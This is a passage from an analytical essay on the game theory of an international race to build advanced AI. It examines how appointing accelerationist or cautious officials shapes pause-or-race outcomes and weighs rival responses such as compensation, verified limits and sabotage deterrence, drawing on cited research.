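| Only the state races | 4 | 2.5 |
| Both race | 2 | 0.5 |
| Only the rival races | 1 | −0.5 |

The official prefers to pause if the rival pauses. If the rival races, the danger already exists, and the official would rather race too than also lose. So if the rival has no such official and races, the state gets 2, the same as without the appointment. If both sides appoint such officials, the pre-emption game becomes a trust game in which a mutual pause is stable.

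The officials still have to trust each other. If they choose at the same time, each will pause only if they think the other is at least two-thirds likely to pause. An official who pauses when the other does not leaves their state with a payoff of 1 instead of 2.

One appointment is enough if the rival moves first and the official can see its move. Without the official, the state would answer a pause by racing, since it would get 4 instead of 3. The rival would expect this and race. Appointing the official commits the state to answering a pause with a pause, so the rival pauses and gets 3 instead of the 2 it would get by racing.

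The state will want to break this promise once the rival has paused, because overruling the official and racing would raise its payoff from 3 to 4. The state is tempted to overrule a bold official when the rival refuses to give way, but a cautious one when the rival has done what the state wanted. The rival therefore needs to believe that a cautious official will stay in control after the pause.

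The official must also not be too fearful. One who believed that a second racer would add much more danger would pause even when the rival raced, leaving the state with a payoff of 1. The best choice in this game is someone who fears the start of a race but would join one that had already begun.

### Does restraint invite exploitation?

Critics of a pause expect a less scrupulous rival to overtake any state that slows down. An official who pauses only if the rival does limits this risk, provided the state finds out in time that the rival is racing. More competitors make the problem worse. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns of a "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious developer determines the outcome. Cautious officials in Washington and Beijing could not prevent a catastrophe caused by a third country or a company that neither controlled.

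A rival also has to worry that the cautious state is pretending. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines the related problem of how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use a decisive lead in AI to threaten their survival, so that they would not attack first. Keeping that promise would not require the United States to slow down, so applying the paper's results to a pause is an inference.

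In their signalling games, state A may be restrained or aggressive, and state B does not know which. A can send a costly signal, and B then decides whether to start a preventive war. If there is no war, A gains the decisive advantage and chooses whether to use it against B.

Suppose that each side would lose 3 in a war, and that an aggressive A would gain 10 by crushing B. A restrained A would pay up to 3 in advance to avoid the war. An aggressive A would pay up to 13, because it would avoid the war and keep the chance to crush B. No upfront payment can therefore prove that A is restrained, since an aggressive A is willing to pay more.

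Appointing a cautious official could fail for the same reason. An aggressive government could accept the official's delays, wait for the rival to relax, and then dismiss the official. In the model, a promise works if a government that breaks it loses at least as much as the prize, which is 10. A reputation for keeping its word may not be worth that much to a state that is about to dominate everyone else.

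Patell and Guest also consider the possibility that a restrained government becomes aggressive, because its leaders change or because power changes them. If B would lose 20 from being crushed, it will risk peace only if the chance of such a change is at most 3/20, or 15 per cent. A cautious official who might be replaced after the next election would give the rival little reassurance.

They nonetheless recommend, among other measures, that the United States appoint people with records of restraint to senior military and political posts. They think this would be weak on its own, partly because a rival may not be able to see how committed those people are. It would be stronger alongside public statements, diplomacy and closer oversight by Congress, which would give a president more to lose by breaking a promise.

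Under a more speculative proposal, the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it did not control and use them remotely. The host could seize or destroy the chips if the United States broke its word. If the commitment were a pause, the same arrangement could discourage the United States from overruling a cautious official. The deposit of chips would have to be very large, and Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that the United States would agree to such terms today.

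Convincing a rival that the government is cautious may also not be enough. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers saw the abilities of Google DeepMind, which built the Go-playing system AlphaGo, as an extension of American state power. Appointing a cautious official might therefore do little to reassure Beijing while American companies were clearly racing.

Most of these difficulties are less severe if the rival is unsure that a decisive advantage is possible, or that the state is about to gain one. The rival then does not need proof of the state's good intentions, and a modest increase in its confidence in them may be enough. This favours appointing a cautious official early, while the stakes are still uncertain, over waiting until one side is close to winning.

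### Why an accelerationist might negotiate the pause

A state that wants a pause has to persuade its own public as well as its rival. In *Hawks, Doves, and Peace*, Mattes and Weeks (2019) used survey experiments to test the old saying that only Nixon, a fierce anti-communist, could go to China. They found that hawks do face less resistance at home than doves when they seek better relations with an enemy.

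Goldfien (2025), in *To Agree or Not to Agree*, gives the usual explanation for why voters trust a hawk's deal more than a dove's. Leaders know more about foreign affairs than voters do. When a dove proposes a deal, voters cannot tell whether circumstances justify it or the dove would have wanted it anyway. A hawk prefers confrontation, so voters infer that a hawk who proposes a deal must have good reasons. They also see such a hawk as a moderate. Schultz (2005), in *The Politics of Risking Peace*, models the choice between hawks and doves when a state does not know whether cooperation with a distrusted adversary is possible. Goldfien credits Schultz with the point that diplomacy moves a hawkish party's leader towards the political centre.

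By this reasoning, an accelerationist who warned that a race had become too dangerous would convince people who dismissed the same warning from a lifelong advocate of caution. This advantage does not depend on frightening the rival into giving way.

The same qualities may count for less abroad, or even work against the negotiator. Goldfien cites studies arguing that foreign governments and publics may find doves more attractive partners because doves sincerely want to cooperate. He also argues that a hawk's advantage depends on elections, because leaders who do not face voters have less need to convince the public, and the elites who can remove them usually know enough about foreign affairs to judge a deal for themselves. In his two cases, an elected hawk made peace with an unelected dove: Ronald Reagan with Mikhail Gorbachev, and Menachem Begin of Israel with Anwar Sadat of Egypt.

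If the pattern held for AI, the delegates most likely to agree on a pause might be a known accelerationist from Washington and a cautious official from Beijing. The evidence for this is thin. It comes from two cases that were chosen because they ended in peace, and neither involved a technology that the countries' own companies were racing to build.

An accelerationist would also have to want the deal, and someone who sincerely believes that racing is safe would not. The state might therefore ask the accelerationist to negotiate the pause and defend it to the public, while a more cautious agency decides whether the rival is complying and when development can resume. The accelerationist's support would matter most if voters feared losing the race, since a cautious official could also win over voters who already wanted a slowdown.

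## How a rival should respond

A rival facing a newly appointed accelerationist needs to predict how the official would respond to a pause or a race, and how long the official will stay in control. It does not need to know why the state chose this person.

### Reading the appointment

An official's first decisions are probably a better guide to their later choices than their reputation is. In the AI race experiment, Fernández Domingos and Han found that participants who chose Unsafe in the first round were more likely to choose it later, although the link was only marginally significant in their fullest analysis. Participants also tended to copy their opponents, so an official who cuts a safety test may only be reacting to the rival, and unprovoked decisions are more revealing.

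The rival should also ask who can overrule the official and what they would lose by doing so, since a mandate that the head of government can change in secret or without losing much deserves little weight.

The rival's own payoffs largely determine which game the two sides are playing. If the official is certain to race, the rival does best to pause in the give-way game, but to race in the trust and pre-emption games. The rival therefore has to judge whether losing would be worse than the extra danger of joining the race.

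A nuclear-armed rival may have less to fear from losing the AGI race than it thinks. James Fearon, a contributor to Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' (2025) *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, doubts that even a state with AGI could be confident of destroying a well-prepared opponent's nuclear weapons in a first strike. Thousands of steps that nobody can test in advance would have to work, and the opponent could add decoys. Without that confidence, the state could not safely invade the opponent or force it to give up anything vital.

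In the model of Roussel and colleagues, two evenly matched states each race, even if the other is racing, unless they consider a catastrophe more than about 8.9 times as bad as a safe win is good. If the loser of a safe race kept half the value of winning, the threshold would fall to about 3.9. A rival that exaggerates the consequences of defeat might therefore race when it would do better to pause.

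### Giving way and asking for compensation

If joining the race would be worse for the rival than losing it, the rival should give way, but it can ask for something in return. In the give-way game, the state gets 4 if the rival pauses and 1 if both race, so the pause is worth 3 to the state. It is worth only 1 to the official, who values a mutual race at 3. The rival should therefore ask the official's superiors for compensation, and ask before it pauses.

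A rival that would rather lose than race has a weak bargaining position. If the state's leaders know this, they also know it will pause without getting anything in return. The rival can demand concessions for pausing only while they are unsure whether it would race.

The rival could ask for compensation, such as access to advanced models, safety research, or a promise that the other state will not use its lead to dominate others. Such a promise is hard to enforce once the other state has the lead. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney suggests that the United States could build it into its AI models, so that they would refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and would block attempts to create a new AI without the same rule, but doubts that the United States would tie its hands this much. Compensation that arrives before the race ends is therefore safer for the rival.

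A rival loses less by giving way if it can catch up later. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, suggests that China might be content to let the Americans reach AGI first, learn from them through espionage and then make better use of the technology. An accelerationist in Washington would serve that strategy well. But Delaney points out that China's shortage of computing power could keep it behind even if it had the same models.

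Researchers at RAND argue that a country that loses the sprint to advanced AI might still pull ahead later if it is better at managing risks and recovering from accidents. This would be more likely if AI caused severe disruption that spread between countries.

### Matching the appointment

The rival could instead appoint an accelerationist of its own. In the give-way game, this leads to the mutual race that both sides fear. In the trust and pre-emption games, the rival would race against the other side's accelerationist anyway, so it gains nothing by appointing its own and might later struggle to stop.

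Matching the other side's appointment also does badly in the earlier contest between two states that each count a catastrophe as a loss of 4. If one state has appointed an official who acts as if the loss were 1, its rival gets a payoff of −0.327 by choosing its own speed. If the rival appoints the same kind of official, its payoff falls to −0.625 and the chance of catastrophe rises from 14 to 25 per cent. The rival would do better to appoint someone who acts as if the loss were 9, which would give it −0.181.

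Jackson and Morelli's bargaining model supports the same conclusion. Suppose two countries each have wealth of 100 and an even chance of winning a war, and one chooses a leader with a political bias of 2.5, who demands a transfer of 8. An unbiased leader of the other country would pay it and keep 92. A leader who was also biased by 2.5 would refuse, and the country would expect to have only 90 after the resulting war.

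Matching a rival's bold appointment makes more sense when boldness only costs money. In the quantity example, an owner facing an aggressive manager did better by hiring one too. States competing to buy chips might be in that position, but states shortening their safety tests probably would not.

### Announcing a match in advance

Before the state chooses, the rival could announce that it will match any accelerationist appointment. In the give-way game, the state would get 4 from the appointment if the rival gave way and 1 if the rival matched it. Without delegates, each side gets 2.5 on average. The announcement therefore removes the expected gain if the state thinks the rival is at least 50 per cent likely to do as it says.

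The state has good reason to doubt that the rival would match, because once the official is in place, matching leaves the rival 1 worse off than giving way. In the contest where the rival counts a catastrophe as a loss of 9, matching would lower its payoff from −0.597 to −1.875.

In the trust game, a threat to answer racing with racing is easier to believe, because racing is the rival's best reply. Fudenberg and Koh rely on such a threat to sustain restraint between two firms. Under their assumptions, a firm that discovers its competitor has started racing does best to race too, whatever else the competitor may be hiding. But in the trust game the appointment would hurt the state even if the rival announced nothing. Announcing the threat is useful only if the state has misjudged the rival, and it may not correct the mistake, since a rival that intended to give way would make the same threat.

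In the give-way game, the rival would have to bind itself first to make the announcement believable, for example by passing a law that hands control to a named official if the state appoints an accelerationist. That would also be strategic delegation. If the state had already made its appointment in secret, or went ahead anyway, both sides would be committed to a race.

Having a moderately firm official already in office is a less dangerous precaution. In Jackson and Morelli's model, a country with a slightly biased leader gives up less to keep the peace, without having to carry out any threat.

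### Waiting for the official to leave

If the mandate looks weak, the rival can wait instead of racing. In the trust game, a rival that pauses while the official races gets 1 a year instead of the 2 it would get by racing. Suppose that waiting for one year leaves a 25 per cent chance that a cautious successor will restore a mutual pause, which is worth 4 a year, and that racing now would remove this chance. Waiting is then better than racing if the restored pause would last more than two years.

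The official may also copy the rival's restraint, as participants in the AI race experiment tended to do. A rival that races in response to the appointment could strengthen the official's case for going faster.

A rival that waits for the official to leave risks letting the state gain a lead it keeps afterward, as a firm that races in secret does in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Experts disagree about how much such a lead would matter. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, unevenly across fields, so that no single moment gives one country complete dominance. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, think a state that fully automated AI research could leave its rivals far behind within months or years. If they are right, even a short wait could put the rival at a serious disadvantage.

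A rival can use the time to make itself harder to hurt. Mazarr recommends better protection for infrastructure, planning for disasters and continued investment in AI, along with a promise not to attack the other side's AI programme. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose a similar strategy that aims neither to win the race nor to slow it. These proposals were written for the United States, but they would suit any rival unsure how reckless a foreign official is, because they are useful whether or not the official is reckless.

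### Dealing with the principal

A delegate who discounts catastrophe will refuse some deals that the state would accept. In the earlier bargaining example, a slowdown by the rival was worth 0.16 to the state and 0.04 to its delegate. If the rival wanted something worth 0.10 in return, the state would agree and the delegate would not.

A principal who appointed the official strategically has a reason not to negotiate with the rival, like Schelling's board of directors, which could not meet to raise its offer. If the principal is willing to negotiate, the rival learns that the official's mandate is weaker than it seemed.

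The rival also has to make it easy for the principal to agree. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, warn that an American president who negotiated under a threat might look weak at home, even if a deal were in the country's interest. Delaney suggests the United States could say it was slowing down because of its own safety concerns. Sharing evidence of danger, such as a test result, would therefore probably work better than issuing an ultimatum. The rival could also offer to slow down first, since Mueller notes that foreign audiences tend to believe actions over words when the two conflict.

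None of this helps if the principal is as willing to risk catastrophe as the delegate. In 2026 President Trump appeared less worried about catastrophe than several leaders of the American companies building AI. A foreign government might have found the companies more receptive than the White House.

### Offering the official something personal

A rival may be able to keep the peace by paying the leader directly, for much less than it would have to pay the state. Jackson and Morelli mention direct payments to leaders as a subject for further study. The leader who receives 3 per cent of any gains would get 0.3 from a transfer of 10 to the state, so the rival could pay them 0.3 directly and save 9.7. The citizens, who had gained 10 by choosing this leader, would get nothing.

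Jackson and Morelli also point out that two biased leaders could "loot each other's countries." Suppose each leader sends 10 to the other's country. Each owns 1 per cent of their own country, so they lose 0.1 from the payment it makes, but they take 3 per cent of the payment it receives, gaining 0.3. The citizens of each country lose 0.2. Two AI officials might similarly let each other's favoured companies operate with little oversight, leaving the public in both countries with more risk.

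A secret payment to an official is bribery. If the payment became known, the principal would probably dismiss the official, cancel the deal and appoint someone more hostile. Other officials might also learn that looking reckless is profitable. The payment would probably not work on someone who sincerely believed that racing was safe and good for their country.

A rival can legally appeal to a national champion's interests. The rival could offer the company customers or access to its market if the company meets certain safety standards. This gives the company a reason to be careful, but also money that it may spend on going faster.

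### Pausing from behind

A laggard that is almost certain to lose may still make the race safer. If the front-runner is hurrying because it fears being overtaken, the laggard can visibly stop, which gives the front-runner time for safety work at little risk to its lead. The laggard gives up a small chance of winning in return for a lower chance of catastrophe.

Whether this works depends on how the official would respond to a pause. In the earlier example from Roussel and colleagues' model, one accelerationist official would race only if the laggard raced, so the laggard was better off pausing.

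An official who thought racing was completely safe would continue regardless. If the laggard paused, its chance of winning would drop from 12 to 3 per cent, while the chance of catastrophe would fall only from 15 to 14.6 per cent. Its payoff would be −0.26, against −0.20 if it raced.

The laggard must also be willing to accept the front-runner's victory, and the front-runner must be able to check that the laggard has stopped. If several laggards are close behind, all of them have to pause. A laggard gives up more by pausing if second place is valuable, as it would be if a slightly weaker AI system could still protect a country.

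The laggard could test the official by taking a short, announced pause and watching whether the official slowed down too. If the front-runner also paused, even briefly, it might find safety problems that made it reluctant to resume. But if the official used the time to extend the lead, the laggard would be worse off.

### Threatening sabotage

A rival could also threaten the AI programme itself. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang have proposed a form of deterrence called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), in which states threaten to sabotage any rival project that might give its owner lasting dominance or escape human control. The attacks could start with secret interference in model training and escalate to cyberattacks and missile strikes on data centres. One possible trigger is a project in which thousands of AI systems do AI research without human involvement.

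MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence, which relies on the threat to strike back after an attack. Tan argues that the loser of an AGI race could not retaliate, because the winner would already dominate it. Sabotage therefore has to come before the race ends. Hendrycks and Khoja accept this and describe MAIM as a threat of pre-emption, not retaliation.

An official who dismisses the risk of an accident may still take sabotage seriously, because it threatens the victory they want. Suppose the official values winning alone at 4, a mutual pause at 3 and a victory by the rival at 2. If successful sabotage would hand victory to the rival, the official does better to pause once the chance of success exceeds 50 per cent, however dangerous they think AI is.

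The threat fails if sabotage only causes a delay, because the state would then be no worse off than if it had paused, and the official would lose nothing by trying. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND made this objection to MAIM. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is useful even against a rival determined to race, because protecting a project takes resources away from research and the rival may choose less dangerous methods to avoid provoking an attack.

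The official may also fear losing their job. A head of government who had tolerated an accelerationist official might dismiss them if their programme brought the country close to war. Delaney expects the American public to care much more about avoiding a nuclear war than about dominating the world through AI. But an attack on a data centre could rally the public behind the official, and Delaney warns that hawks might win the argument by portraying restraint as submission.

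### Can a rival carry out the threat?

Hendrycks and Khoja say that AI projects are easy targets, since they need huge data centres that are hard to hide underground, and most laboratories have lax security. The supply chains for the best AI chips are also fragile.

Others doubt that sabotage could stop a determined state. Mazarr argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favours an international halt to advanced AI development, points out in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that developers can restart an interrupted training run from a saved copy. Even the Stuxnet computer worm, which attacked Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only about 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises MIRI describes, sabotage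 slowed both sides but never stopped them. That was in April 2025, before models such as Anthropic's Mythos, whose skill at finding software flaws helps both attackers and defenders.

Threats to sabotage can also be deterred. Wildeford and Delaney note that in 2018 the United States said it might use nuclear weapons in response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war.

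Delaney estimates a 70 per cent chance that China would expect an American monopoly on superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If it did, Delaney puts the chance that China would mount attacks delaying American AI by at least six months at 60 per cent, and the chance that the United States would then back down at 60 per cent. Together these imply about a 25 per cent chance that China would attack and the United States would back down. If an accelerationist American official halved the chance of backing down, that figure would fall to about 13 per cent, and lower still if China expected this and decided not to attack. A bold official may therefore protect a state's AI programme from sabotage even if they can't persuade the rival to stop racing.

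### Officials who discount threats too

One of MIRI's conditions for deterrence is that the other side responds to costs and benefits. It warns that fear, ambition, domestic politics or a leader's psychology could lead a state to take risks that look irrational from outside. An accelerationist who is optimistic about avoiding accidents may also be optimistic that sabotage would fail. In the example above, an official who put the chance of successful sabotage at 30 per cent when it was 60 per cent would race. The rival would then have to attack or show that it had been bluffing.

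Such an official might also try to finish before the rival could act. Mazarr argues that a state which reached superintelligence first could prevent the attack. If the official believes this, the threat of attack gives them a reason to hurry and to hide their work. Wildeford and Delaney describe a similar strategy for the United States, which would protect its data centres, conceal its progress and promise massive retaliation.

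Vague threats are especially risky against an optimist. A cautious official would probably stay well back from a vague line, but an optimistic one may assume that the limit is further away. The rival should therefore make clear exactly what would trigger an attack, even though Hendrycks and Khoja argue that deterrence does not need precise red lines, and Mueller notes that an exact line lets an opponent go right up to it safely.

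According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), sabotage also requires AI projects to be secure enough to keep dangerous models away from terrorists and other non-state groups, but open enough for governments to watch and disrupt each other's work. If projects became too secure for secret sabotage, only missile strikes would be left, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider dangerously unstable.

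A rival that threatens sabotage should offer to limit its own programme too. Delaney thinks the United States would probably escalate if China attacked American projects while racing ahead itself, but might accept a slowdown by both sides.

### Offering verified limits

Verified limits suit the trust game, where each side would pause if it were confident the other would too. They are harder to agree on with an accelerationist, who expects less benefit from them and has more reason to cheat.

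In the earlier example, where winning was worth 1, the bold delegate would gain 0.06 by cheating. If inspectors caught half of all violations, the penalty would have to reduce the delegate's payoff by more than 0.12, the equivalent of a 12-point drop in the chance of winning. Cutting off the supply of chips might do that, but a warning about the danger would not.

An accelerationist might accept inspections more readily than limits on speed. In a collection with Brundage, Fearon and others, Sarah Kreps argues that a fast but open race could be more stable than a slow and secretive one, because states are most likely to miscalculate when they don't know how far their rivals have got. Published test results and records of computing power would reduce that uncertainty without slowing anyone down. Miles Brundage disagrees, arguing that companies are already cutting corners on safety to compete.

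A company might want common standards for commercial reasons. In the same collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies, which would require military AI to be visibly different from civilian AI, for example by running on separate hardware. Companies that joined could charge governments more and avoid being shut out of valuable markets. The proposed cartel would not limit how fast AI develops, so it would reduce suspicion more than it would reduce the danger of an accident.

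Getting inspectors in is difficult. Hendrycks and Khoja believe that the threat of sabotage would push states to accept them. MIRI objects that a state needs inspectors to know when to carry out its threat, but can get them only if the threat has already worked. It suggests monitoring the manufacture of advanced chips and the construction of large data centres, which are easier to see than progress inside a laboratory. Limits on chips and data centres would also delay some of the benefits of AI, so an accelerationist would probably resist them.

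### Choosing a reply

More than one row of the table may apply, and some responses work better together, such as approaching the principal and offering verified limits.

| What the rival finds | Reply | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| The state has not yet made the appointment | Announce a matching appointment, or install a moderately firm official first | The state may not believe the announcement, and carrying it out could be disastrous |
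| Joining the race would be worse than losing | Give way and ask the principal for compensation | The state may realise that the rival would give way for nothing |
| The contest is costly but not catastrophic, as in buying chips | Appoint an equally bold official | Both sides usually end up worse off than if neither had delegated |
| The mandate is weak or about to end | Hold back, wait and build resilience | The state may gain a lasting lead |
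| A more cautious principal can overrule the official | Negotiate with the principal | The principal may refuse to talk or fear looking weak |
| The official or company is mainly seeking personal gain | Offer lawful commercial benefits | The offer may pay for more racing, and a secret payment would be bribery |
| The rival is far behind and the official would answer a pause with a pause | Pause from behind | The rival loses ground if the official races anyway |
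| The official ignores accidents but fears failure or dismissal | Threaten sabotage and offer mutual limits | Sabotage may only cause delay, and could start a war |
| The official ignores threats as well | Avoid threats, approach the principal and build resilience | The official still sets the pace if the principal won't intervene |
| Both sides would pause if they trusted each other | Offer verified limits with penalties that the official cares about | Inspectors may miss violations |
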